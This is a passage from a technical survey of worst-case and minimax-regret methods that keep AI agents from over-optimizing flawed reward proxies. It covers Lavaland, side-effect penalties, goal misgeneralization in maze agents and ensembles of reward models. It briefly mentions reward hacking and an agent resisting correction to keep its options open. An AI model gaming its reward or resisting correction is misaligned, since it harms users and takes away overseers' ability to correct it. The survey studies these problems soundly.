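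Their comparison is also stricter than Cohen and Hutter's, which measures the agent against a mentor starting from the agent's current position. By that standard, an agent that has gone through the wrong door matches its mentor, since nobody could do better from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues start the mentor from the agent's original position, so going through the wrong door counts as a failure.

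They guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. They report that Kosoy (2019) proved a stronger result, that the agent eventually does as well as possible even though the mentor doesn't. That result requires a mentor who never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one, and it assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses about the world.

### What the human has to know

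All these guarantees except the guardrail's depend on a person or policy that already handles the omitted attribute well. If the operators of a recommender don't know how their choices affect community well-being, an agent that learns from them can match their performance and still gradually reduce that well-being. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want a mentor who is almost always safe in high-stakes uses, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

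Demonstrating what to do requires less of a supervisor than judging an agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may not recognize a dangerous series of actions, even one they would never have taken themselves. An agent that hands over control benefits from the supervisor's habits, including ones the supervisor couldn't explain, whereas one that asks permission to carry out a plan needs the supervisor to foresee the consequences.

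Zhang and colleagues also assume that the robot already has a list of features that the user understands. The omitted attribute doesn't have to be on the list. A user who hears "May I leave this door open?" may remember that the cat could escape, even if the robot has no concept of a cat. Asking works when people can easily connect the feature with what they care about. The question "May I show 10 percent more quizzes?" is clear, but few people could say what the change would do to a community over several years.

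The human also has to be available when the agent needs them. If Zhang and colleagues' robot gets no answer, it can stay where it is. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no such fallback when its worst-case value is zero, because maxmin then rates every action as equally bad, including those that cause a catastrophe. The designer must therefore specify in advance what the agent should do if the mentor is away.

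## Experiments in small simulated worlds

Most of the guarantees so far apply to agents that nobody has built. Researchers have built simpler worst-case planners and run them in worlds with a few dozen squares or states, where the map makes it obvious what the agent should do. These trials measure how cautious a planner is, but not all of them check whether it still gets anything done.

### A robot that has never seen lava

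Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned their lava example into a grid called Lavaland. The designer imagines a map that is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. She writes a proxy that rewards reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then has to work on a map that is 5 percent lava, which the true objective penalizes but the proxy doesn't include.

The robot treats the proxy as evidence about the true objective. It assumes that the designer tends to write proxies that produce good behaviour on the map she had in mind:

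$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ and $w^*$ are the weights that the proxy and the true objective give to each feature of the terrain. The proxy produces the path $\xi$ on the designer's map, $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along that path, and $\beta$ reflects how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true objective.

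The designer's map has no lava, so the lava count is zero and the true weight on lava has no effect on this formula. The designer would have written the same proxy whether they hated lava or loved it. The robot therefore learns a lot about grass but remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start, which makes it cautious about terrain the designer never considered.

To plan, the robot samples possible true objectives and applies maxmin to the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried taking the worst objective once for the whole path, and separately at every step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic because it can combine penalties that no single user's objective would include together. It also kept the robot out of lava much more reliably. They suggest this is because the sample is small. The whole-path version needs one sampled objective that penalizes every dangerous kind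 of terrain, whereas the step-by-step version needs only some objective in the sample to penalize each kind.

In this simple version, the robot reliably avoided lava and did much better than one that took the proxy literally. In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree on the designer's map. On the new map, some cells register as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that relies on only one sensor can mistake these cells for the target, but the worst-case planner heads for a target that both sensors identify.

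These experiments measured only the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, so a robot that never left its starting square would have had a perfect score. The published example paths end at the target, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report how often the robot got there.

### What the robot compares its path with

How willing the robot is to move depends on the reference point from which it measures rewards. In an invented example, two possible users both value reaching the target at 10. The first loses 1 for each grass cell crossed and 20 for each lava cell. The second loses 4 for each grass cell but gains 20 for each lava cell. The path on the designer's map crossed one grass cell, so it was worth 9 to the first user and 6 to the second. On the new map the robot can stay put, cross three grass cells or cross one lava cell.

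| | Lava-hater | Lava-lover | Worst gain over staying put | Worst gain over the designer's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Cross the grass | 7 | −2 | −2 | −8 |
| Cross the lava | −10 | 30 | −10 | −19 |

When outcomes are measured relative to the starting position, the robot gets the best worst-case outcome by staying there. Measuring them relative to the designer's path makes the robot cross the grass instead, because staying would lose what the designer expected to get. The robot avoids the lava in both cases.

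Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared both of these reference points with a third, based on all the paths on the map. For each possible objective, the third subtracts the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of every path's reward. When one path is far better than the others, this logarithm is close to that path's reward, so the rule resembles minimax regret. In the example, the rule would send the robot through the lava. Crossing the lava falls 17 short of the lava-hater's best option, while staying falls 30 short of the lava-lover's best option and crossing the grass falls 32 short.

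In preliminary trials, the designer's path worked best as a reference point. The researchers think this is because the two maps were so alike that the robot could usually find a path similar to the one from the designer's map, and they expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. Lava covered only 5 percent of the cells, so the robot could usually avoid it with a short detour. A map with a river of lava between the robot and the target would have been a harder test of whether caution stops the robot from acting.

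### Asking questions to reduce regret

Regan and Boutilier let their planner question the user. Each reward is known only to lie within an interval, and the planner uses minimax regret both to choose a policy and to decide what to ask.

The experiments compute minimax regret by alternating between a planner and an adversary. Suppose an agent divides its time between two jobs. Job A is worth between 0 and 10 to the user, and job B between 4 and 6. The planner starts with a single scenario, in which A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, and assigns all the agent's time to A. The adversary then finds the scenario in which this plan has the most regret. In that scenario, A is worth 0 and B is worth 6, so the regret is 6. The planner adds this scenario to its list and splits the time equally, which reduces the largest regret to 3. The adversary can't find a scenario with higher regret, so the process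 stops.

The adversary's turn takes the most computation, because it has to choose the rewards and the best rival policy for those rewards together. Regan and Boutilier found that exact computation was feasible only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10 percent. Maxmin takes much less computation, since it needs only two linear programs.

The planner asks whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its interval, so either answer halves the interval. It asks about wide intervals that often matter to its own policy or the adversary's. In the example, asking whether A is worth at least 5 cuts the largest regret from 3 to less than 1, whatever the answer, while asking the same about B cuts it only to about 2.7. A maxmin agent would spend all its time on B, because B is worth at least 4 and A might be worth nothing. If it chose questions based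 only on its own policy, it would keep asking about B and never learn whether A was worth 10.

Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret to choose questions about rewards in 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and 50 rewards. The planner needed fewer than 100 questions on average to prove that its policy was optimal, and it had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50. About 68 percent of the original uncertainty about rewards remained at the end, because most of it didn't affect the decision. A planner that always asked about the reward with the widest range of possible values left only about 16 percent, but its regret fell more slowly.

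Another problem had 900 rewards and involved two servers sharing three units of computing resources. When questions were selected using minimax regret, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 percent of the rewards. When they were selected in the same way using maxmin, they covered 68 percent of the rewards and the results were worse. In the random problems, the minimax-regret planner soon had better worst-case values than the maxmin planner, even though only maxmin directly maximizes those values, because its questions had ruled out more of the bad possibilities that mattered.

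So an agent can do well without knowing most of what its user wants, if it asks about the right things. However, the simulated user answered every question correctly. Assuming correct answers is reasonable for a server reporting how much it gains from extra memory, but less so for people asked about community well-being.

### How much freedom the adversary has

In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) apply minimax regret to planning when the costs and effects of actions are uncertain. They argue that standard maxmin planning is too conservative, partly because it usually lets the adversary choose the worst conditions again at every step.

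One test involves an underwater glider that will leave at an unknown time of day. Suppose, with invented costs, that the first leg of one route costs 1 in the morning and 5 in the evening, and the second leg costs 5 in the morning and 1 in the evening. This route costs 6 in total whenever the glider leaves, and the only alternative always costs 8. An adversary that chooses the time separately for each leg can pick evening for the first and morning for the second, which can't happen within one day, and raise the total to 10. The maxmin planner therefore takes the route that costs 8.

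Rigter and colleagues divide regret into a part for each step, so that the planner can work backwards from the goal:

$$\text{reg}(s,\pi)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[Q^{\text{gap}}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\text{reg}(s',\pi)\Big]$$

$Q^{\text{gap}}(s,a)$ is how much worse action $a$ is in state $s$ than the best available action under the same conditions, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. No other route is better than the glider's cheaper route in the morning or in the evening, so its gap is zero on both legs whatever the adversary chooses, and the regret planner takes it.

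The method is exact when the uncertainties at different steps are independent. Otherwise, an adversary that can switch conditions at every step may exaggerate the regret. Rigter and colleagues therefore make the adversary keep the same conditions for several steps. Longer commitments gave better policies but took more computing time.

The experiments tested the method on choosing medical treatments, a rescue mission across a grid with hidden swamps and obstacles, and the glider problem, which used real forecasts of currents in the Norwegian Sea. The method generally had a lower maximum regret than its competitors, including standard maxmin. One exact method for a restricted class of policies also did well, but it couldn't solve the medical problems within ten minutes. When the policies were tested on 100 new sets of conditions, the method's advantage over its competitors held in the medical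 and rescue problems but was less clear for the glider.

These results are good evidence for the algorithm but weaker evidence that minimizing regret makes an agent more useful. Rigter and colleagues score every method by its maximum regret, which maxmin isn't designed to minimize. Their framework also gives an infinite cost to any policy that might never reach its goal, so the experiments could not have revealed a planner's preference for doing nothing.

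### Caution that nobody programmed

In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues wanted an agent to find the safe option for itself. In their simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25 and represents asking for help, though the agent isn't told this. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters instead of digits, so the sensible choice is to ask for help. An agent relying on a single neural network to predict rewards asked for help less than 2 percent of the time.

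The method measures uncertainty with 2,000 networks trained on the same images from different starting points. Their predictions are similar for familiar digits but tend to differ for anything unfamiliar. To build a policy, the method repeatedly draws $N$ of the networks and improves the policy against the average of the $k$ lowest predictions. This is close to a worst case when $k=1$ and $N=20$, written 1-of-20, and is an ordinary average when $k=N$.

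| Images shown to the 1-of-20 policy | Asks for help: one policy for all images | Asks for help: a separate policy for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 3–6% (range for the policies tested) | 68% |
| Familiar digits | under 2% | under 2% |

The agent still did its original job. All the policies, including the most cautious, classified between 96.9 and 99.4 percent of familiar digits correctly.

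The gap between the two columns again comes from how much freedom the adversary has. When one policy has to cover every image, the adversary must pick networks that predict low rewards across the whole collection, and a network that predicts a low reward for calling a boot a 4 may predict a high one for calling a shirt a 4. With a separate policy for each image, the adversary can pick the networks that predict the lowest rewards for that image, regardless of what they predict for the others.

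Other tasks removed the obvious safe choice. In one, there is no help action, and both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one rise with the digit. Calling an image a 9 earns 10 if correct and loses about 1.2 if wrong, while calling it a 0 earns 1 or loses about 0.2. The more pessimistic policies named lower digits when they saw clothing, without being told that low digits were safer. In another task, help is available only when a signal is on, and asking for it at any other time carries the heaviest penalty. When the cautious policies saw unfamiliar images, they asked for help if it was available. If it wasn't, they never asked and named low digits instead.

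Earlier rules needed a designer to specify the baseline option, but here the agent learns it from the data, because the safe option is the one whose value all the networks agree on. The agent needs enough data to learn this. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1 percent of the digits, greater pessimism didn't make the agent ask for help more often, because the networks hadn't learned that help reliably gave a small reward. With 10 percent of the digits, the effect of pessimism was even stronger than with all of them.

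Cautious agents also asked for help more often when the reward for asking was higher. When that reward was 0.5 instead of 0.25, they asked almost every time they saw an unfamiliar image. On familiar digits, the most cautious policy asked up to 7.6 percent of the time. A very cautious agent with a well-rewarded safe option may therefore do little work in an unfamiliar setting but remain productive in a familiar one.

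The last task is a driving game. The car earns 1 point for each square it moves forward, loses 2 for each square off the road, and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. It sees two squares ahead but can drive three squares per step. In training, obstacles appear only beside the road. After training, Mohammedalamen and colleagues put them on the road. The ordinary policies kept driving at nearly full speed. The more pessimistic ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds, because some networks had generalized from collisions beside the road to collisions on it.

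The policies acted cautiously in these tasks because the new situations looked unfamiliar. Even the most cautious policy read letters such as O, S and I as digits, since they resemble 0, 5 and 1. A policy might also fail to be cautious about a post that slowly harms a community, because the post could look just as familiar.

### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also leave the proxy alone and subtract a penalty for changing the world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which dates from 2020, penalizes changes in what the agent could go on to achieve. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give its formula:

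$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$R$ is the proxy reward, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The $n$ auxiliary goals are usually random, and $Q_i$ is how well the agent could achieve goal $i$ after taking the action. If the agent pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it out, it can no longer achieve any goal that needs the crate elsewhere, so the penalty is large.

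The penalty can be read as a worst case over possible users. (This reading follows from simple algebra and is not a claim from the literature on AUP.) Suppose every possible user values the proxy reward and puts a weight of $\lambda/n$ on each of the agent's abilities, but the agent doesn't know whether the user wants each ability to rise or fall. The worst value of an action over all these users equals the AUP reward. In the earlier proof about opposites, no gain could make up for a change that one possible user disliked. Here some actions can still be worthwhile, because every user values the proxy reward and $\lambda$ limits how much the disputed changes can matter.

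The agent stops acting when $\lambda$ is greater than the best ratio of reward to change in its abilities that any plan offers. Suppose, as an invented example, that it has only two plans. Pushing a crate out of the way earns 10 and changes its abilities by 4 on average, while walking round the crate earns 8 and changes them by 1. The best ratio is then 8, so the agent stops acting when $\lambda$ is greater than 8.

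| Penalty $\lambda$ | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Pushes the crate |
| Between 2/3 and 8 | Walks round it |
| Above 8 | Nothing |

The middle range of $\lambda$ is wide here because the agent gives up little reward by walking round the crate. If the detour earned 3 and changed the agent's abilities by 2, it would never be the best choice. The agent would push the crate when $\lambda$ was below 2.5 and do neither when it was higher.

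Turner and colleagues tested AUP with a single penalty size, $\lambda=0.01$, so their results don't show how large a penalty makes an agent give up. Their agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner in one grid, and without bumping into a pacing human in another. After ten steps, they revealed a true objective and added what the agent could still earn under it to the agent's score. When the true objective rewarded the goal and penalized the side effect, AUP outscored an ordinary agent by 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the other. When they reversed that objective, AUP scored only 2 and 20 points lower than the ordinary agent. They also drew 1,000 random objectives. AUP did better than the ordinary agent on 78 percent of them in the crate world but only 49 percent in the world with the human, and they don't know why the two worlds differ.

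An idle agent might have scored nearly as well. With the discount factor of 0.996, staying at the goal forever is worth 250 points, and starting ten steps late loses only about 10 of them. As long as waiting did no harm, an agent that stood still until it learned the true objective would have kept almost all of the 472-point advantage. This scoring rewards keeping options open, so it can't clearly distinguish an agent that works carefully from one that does nothing.

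The same work also suggests how large a penalty should be. If the user has a fixed chance $p$ of revealing the true objective at each step, the best plan weights the agent's ability to pursue future objectives by $p/(1-p)$ relative to its immediate reward. This weight is about 0.01 if the user takes 100 steps on average to reveal the objective, and 1 if the user takes two. The theorem averages over possible objectives instead of taking the worst. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent trying to keep its own options open may resist correction.

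*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) counts the effects on other agents instead. The agent receives its own reward plus the reward others will get, multiplied by a caring coefficient, $\alpha$. In one experiment, two agents each need the same key to make a box. The table gives their rewards after the first agent has learned its policy.

| $\alpha$ | First agent's behaviour | First agent | Second agent |
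|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so it is worthwhile once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/90. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and spares the second a loss of 8, so $\alpha$ has to exceed 1. The agent does not stop working at any value of $\alpha$. In another illustration, a high coefficient makes the agent do too much. An agent that gives a little weight to a neighbour's garden walks round it, while one that gives it ten times as much weight gives up 50 points for a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

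This experiment uses average rewards, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also define a worst-case version, which counts only the possibility that leaves others worst off. They illustrate it with several agents who take turns playing with a doll. With averaging, the agent leaves the doll near most of the others. With the worst-case version, it puts the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. Only a third version makes it leave the doll where it found it. That version counts losses compared with the starting position but gives no credit for gains, and moving the doll would make one of the others walk farther.

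The worst-case version can also prevent an agent from ever finishing its task. The agent counts the effect on others only when the task ends, so if that effect is bad, the agent can gain by delaying the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent loses 1 point per step, that the discount factor is 0.99 and that the worst-off agent who follows will get −20. The agent loses 100 points if it continues forever and $1+19.8\alpha$ if it finishes at once. The second loss is larger if $\alpha$ is above 5, so above that value the agent never finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen under their average rule if there is no discounting, the agent loses points on every step and it always has some way to finish.

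### Features chosen in advance

In all these worlds, the researchers decided beforehand what the agent could represent. Regan and Boutilier gave their planner a complete list of rewards to ask about, and Zhang, Durfee and Singh gave their robot a list of carpets. In the simplest version of Lavaland, the robot has a feature for lava even though the designer forgot to use it. That feature marks lava as something a user might care about, but the robot has no information about whether lava is good or bad.

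Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a harder version, in which the robot has no feature that stands for lava. It instead receives 50 numbers for each cell, whose typical values depend on the terrain. The designer fits her proxy to examples of dirt, grass and targets. The robot still avoided lava about as well as before, because lava produced unusual numbers and the possible true objectives gave those numbers different rewards. But when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse. The classifier could label a lava cell as a target, which left the planner with much less evidence that the cell was unusual. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that their method would probably fail if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, since none of the objectives it considers would be close to the true one.

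AUP has the same limit. In Turner and colleagues' grids, the state includes the crate's position, so random auxiliary goals can depend on it. If the state included only the robot's position, and the crate never blocked the robot's path, pushing the crate into the corner would affect none of those goals and the penalty would be zero. In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' driving game, the agent had no list of hazards, but it could see obstacles on the screen and had already lost points for hitting them beside the road. A recommender that observes only clicks and revenue has no comparable experience of community well-being, so a large penalty or a more pessimistic policy would not necessarily make it more careful about that well-being.

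## Experiments with trained networks and language models

In a small grid, an experimenter can count how often a policy visits each square. A traffic simulator or a language model has far too many states for that, so the agent must learn its policy from samples. It must also estimate how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy, because that distance determines how bad the worst case looks. An error in this estimate changes which policy ranks best under the worst-case rule.

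### Five tasks with a flawed proxy

Liu and colleagues tested their maxmin method on five tasks. The method optimizes the agent's policy for the worst case among true rewards that have a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. They trained the agent on the proxy alone, then scored it on a true reward.

| Task | The proxy rewards | The true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: cars merge onto a highway | Speed, gentle acceleration, distance between cars | Replaces speed with commute time |
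| Pandemic: a government sets lockdown levels | Few infections, low lockdown levels, gradual changes | Adds political cost |
| Glucose: a pump gives insulin to a simulated patient | Low expected cost | Counts health risk instead |
| Tomato: a robot waters plants on a grid | Watered tomatoes, plus a large bonus at a sprinkler | Counts only watered tomatoes |
| Language model: a chatbot answers prompts | The score from a small reward model | The score from a much larger reward model |

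A reward model is a network that learns from comparisons between answers to predict which answer people would prefer.

The main comparison was with ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which penalizes the whole departure from the reference policy. In the three tasks with continuous states, both methods train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Its output gives an estimate of how many times more often the new policy produces a given behaviour than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original ORPO code had hardly learned anything. In the traffic task its loss stayed near 1.4, the value for a network that always gives the two policies equal probability. They trained it for much longer, which brought the loss below 0.2, and added a version of ORPO with this better discriminator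 to the comparison.

They ran each method with five random seeds. To choose $r$, they trained a policy at each value from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked the value with the highest worst-case return. This was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both the tomatoes and the language model. This procedure doesn't use the true reward, which nobody would have in practice. ORPO's developers did use it to tune their penalty.

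The chosen values of $r$ do not measure the actual correlation. The procedure also favours high values, because it scores each policy against the adversary that policy was trained against, and a higher $r$ makes the adversary weaker. For example, the same traffic policy, trained at $r = 0.3$, has a worst case of −268 when evaluated at 0.3 but −22 when evaluated at 0.9.

### Better worst cases at some cost

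The table gives true returns in each task's own units (thousands for glucose). The worst-case returns are in standard deviations of the possible true rewards, on a scale where the reference policy always scores 0.

| Task | True return: reference | True return: ORPO | True return: maxmin | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
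| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Maxmin had a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks and beat the reference policy on the true reward in each. In three tasks, though, it improved on the reference policy by less than ORPO did. The improvement was about a third smaller in the language task (0.35 against 0.54) and about a quarter smaller in the traffic and tomato tasks. Maxmin also had a lower proxy return than ORPO in the tomato task (8.24 against 9.10), but weaker pursuit of the proxy can't explain the smaller improvements in the other two. Its proxy return was slightly higher than ORPO's in the traffic task (1,547 against 1,543) and at least as high in the language task.

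Every worst-case return in the table is negative, including those for maxmin. Following the reference policy would have scored 0, so an agent that solved the maxmin problem exactly would have preferred it to all of the trained policies. Liu and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their formula. The trained agents were less cautious than the maxmin rule required, and the user did better because of it. A developer who required a positive worst-case return before replacing the reference policy would have rejected five policies that each raised the true reward.

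The true worst case may be even lower, because these figures leave out situations that the reference policy never visits, where the possible loss has no limit. In the traffic task, ORPO spent about 0.04 percent of its time in such situations, while the discriminator detected none for maxmin. In the tomato task, the better-trained version of ORPO had a better worst case (−1.09) than maxmin in familiar situations but entered unfamiliar ones three times as often. Maxmin therefore has the better overall worst case only if an unfamiliar situation could cause a loss of more than about 13,500 standard deviations.

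Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 random weightings of the true reward's features at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The reference policy had the lowest average return at every correlation, while Maxmin had the highest average and the lowest variance over much of the range. Leaving the reference policy therefore helped the average user in these samples, even though the worst case was a loss.

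### The political cost of a lockdown policy

The pandemic task is the clearest test of an omitted attribute, because its true reward is the proxy reward minus a political cost. A policy's proxy return minus its true return therefore equals the political cost it caused.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −12.01 | −12.01 | 0 |
| ORPO | −10.61 | −12.84 | 2.23 |
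| ORPO, better discriminator | −11.06 | −11.06 | 0 |
| Maxmin | −11.01 | −11.01 | 0 |
| Maxmin with known features | −5.93 | −9.90 | 3.97 |

ORPO raised the proxy by 1.40 but caused a political cost of 2.23, leaving the user worse off than under the reference policy. Maxmin made a smaller improvement but caused no political cost. ORPO achieved the same result when given the better discriminator alone, so most of the benefit came from estimating more accurately how unusual the behaviour was.

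The last row shows a version of maxmin that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of the features in the proxy. It had the highest true return and did the most damage to the omitted attribute. (Another table in the same paper implies a true return of about −9.09 for this policy, which would put the political cost at about 3.2.) For the user in this experiment, the fall in infections and the other improvements outweighed the political cost. A user who minded the political cost twice as much would have been worse off with this policy than with the reference policy, but would still have gained from ordinary maxmin.

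The reference policy's proxy and true returns are identical, so it seems never to have caused any political cost. This makes the omission very hard to detect in advance, because the proxy and true reward agree completely on familiar behaviour and a developer who measured their correlation there would find a value close to 1. At $r=1$ the maxmin penalty disappears for familiar situations, leaving only the unlimited penalty for unfamiliar ones as protection.

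In theory, maxmin protects an attribute that never varies under the reference policy by avoiding everything new. This depends on a network that can detect new situations, and the protection failed in the pandemic task. The reference policy never caused a political cost, so any situation with one was new, yet the discriminator flagged no unfamiliar situations for any policy. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have been undertrained or unable to recognize rare events.

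### When more pessimism makes the agent worse

In the exact theory, lowering $r$ makes the agent more cautious until it follows the reference policy. The trained agents behaved differently. The table shows the true returns of maxmin policies at several settings, in the same units as before.

| $r$ in training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
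| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.27 | −118.3 | 7.68 |
| 0.4 | −733 | −19.21 | −113.5 | 8.24 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 | 7.38 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.01 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2 | 0.37 |

In 23 of the 36 combinations of task and setting that Liu and colleagues report for these four tasks, the agent left the user worse off than the reference policy did. They attribute the poor results at low $r$ to over-conservatism, in which the agent prepares for such extreme rewards that its general performance suffers. But an agent whose only fault was over-conservatism would have kept the reference policy's return. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, the agents began training as copies of the reference policy, yet at $r=0.1$ they all moved to policies with a lower true return and a negative estimated worst case.

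Estimation error is a likely cause, although the experiments don't isolate it. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, which is about 10 at $r=0.1$ and 0.5 at $r=0.9$. The same error in measuring the departure from the reference policy therefore counts about twenty times as much at the lower, more pessimistic setting. A noisy penalty that large can change the agent's behavior at random instead of keeping it close to the reference policy. A developer who wants inaction as a fallback would do better to compare the finished policy with the reference policy and keep the reference policy if the finished one looks worse.

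Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate $r$ of 0.3 or 0.4, but both values did badly in the pandemic and glucose tasks. They also suggest estimating $r$ by having someone score a sample of familiar situations on the true reward. If 100 such scores gave a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63, and a cautious developer would use the lower end. Alternatively, they suggest applying minimax regret to $r$ itself, which means looking for a policy that always performs nearly as well as the best policy for whichever correlation turns out to be right. They have not tested either idea.

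### Features the agent never saw

Liu and colleagues' second concern about worst-case training is that the adversary may choose rewards no real user would hold. They address this with the version of maxmin that uses known features. In the traffic task, for example, the adversary can change how much the user cares about speed, acceleration and distance, but it cannot single out one particular arrangement of cars for a penalty.

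The policy trained on known features had the only positive guarantees in the experiments. Against the worst weighting of the features in the proxy, it scored 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task, where the reference policy scores 0. Ordinary maxmin scored −0.06 and −1.11. Liu and colleagues then let the adversary use the features of the true reward, including commute time and political cost, which the agent had never seen. The scores of the policy trained on known features fell to −0.12 and −0.17, while ordinary maxmin's scores stayed the same.

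No user in this policy's uncertainty set objected when a change reduced infections at a political cost, just as none objected to the hoax that scored well on every listed feature. Ordinary maxmin still gave some protection because it penalizes unusual behaviour of any kind. But the narrower set was not clearly worse, since its policy fell behind ordinary maxmin only in the traffic task and was still well ahead in the pandemic task after the new feature was added.

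The worst-case weights can also help a designer see which attributes make a policy vulnerable. For the pandemic policy trained on known features, the adversary put a weight of 0.97 on political cost. For the ordinary maxmin policy, the weight was zero because that policy caused no political cost. After seeing the first result, a designer could add political cost to the proxy, but only if someone had thought to include it in the test.

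### Training on the levels where two goals differ

An agent can also neglect an attribute that its reward does count, if ignoring the attribute rarely lowers the reward during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies this with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is in the top-left corner of almost every training maze. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does well in training but ignores the cheese when it is somewhere else.

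Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over the training mazes. If 0.5 percent of them have the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that fails in all of those loses at most 0.5 percent of the largest possible reward. Training that stops within 1 percent of the best average may therefore produce a mouse with the wrong goal. Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the mazes in which the mouse's reward falls furthest short of the best it could have earned. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. The paper proves that a policy within 1 percent of the minimax-regret optimum is also within 1 percent of the best return on any mixture of the available mazes.

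The researchers ran the experiments in three worlds and varied the share of training levels in which the two goals required different behaviour. The first world was the maze with the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the mouse might learn to go to the dish rather than to the cheese. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests and might learn to collect keys for their own sake.

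Average-reward training needed levels that distinguished the two goals to make up about 10 percent of the total in the first and third worlds, and about 1 percent in the second. Below that, the mouse pursued the wrong goal. In the first world, every version of regret training succeeded with 1 percent, and some succeeded with fewer. The best version could edit mazes as well as replay them, and had access to the highest reward attainable in each one. With this version, the mouse learned the right goal in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

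Regret training did not always find its optimum. Every version that had to estimate regret failed when too small a share of levels was informative, because the adversary can only replay mazes it has already encountered. When no levels were informative, training succeeded only if the adversary's edits could create informative ones, for instance by moving the cheese.

The world with keys and chests was the most difficult, and the editing method with estimated regret did worse there than average-reward training. The method estimated the best possible reward in a maze from the highest reward the mouse had obtained there so far. In levels with ten keys and only three chests, the mouse rarely found a good solution, so this estimate was too low, and the adversary's estimate of regret was low even where the true regret was high. Calculating the correct value required checking up to 21,600 orders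 of collecting keys and chests in a single small maze, and the same calculation would be impossible for a recommender.

In some mazes, the randomly placed walls blocked off the cheese completely, so every mouse gets zero. A maxmin adversary could keep choosing these mazes, and the mouse would learn nothing. The regret methods quickly stopped choosing them, because no policy has any regret there.

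None of this helps when the reward omits an attribute. The study assumes that the reward is correct in both rare and common mazes. If the designers had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner and forgotten the cheese, going to the corner would have produced no regret, and the adversary could not have increased regret by moving the cheese.

### Several reward models and the lowest score

Developers of language models usually estimate the uncertainty set from the disagreement among several reward models. They train these models on the same human comparisons with different random seeds, and treat each one as a possible true objective. A strict worst-case rule then assigns each answer the lowest score any of the models gives it.

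*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) reported that ensembles of reward models reduce the harm from optimizing a flawed score too hard. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) concluded that they make reward hacking less severe but do not eliminate it. In an invented example that shows both the benefit and the limit, five reward models score three answers to the same question.

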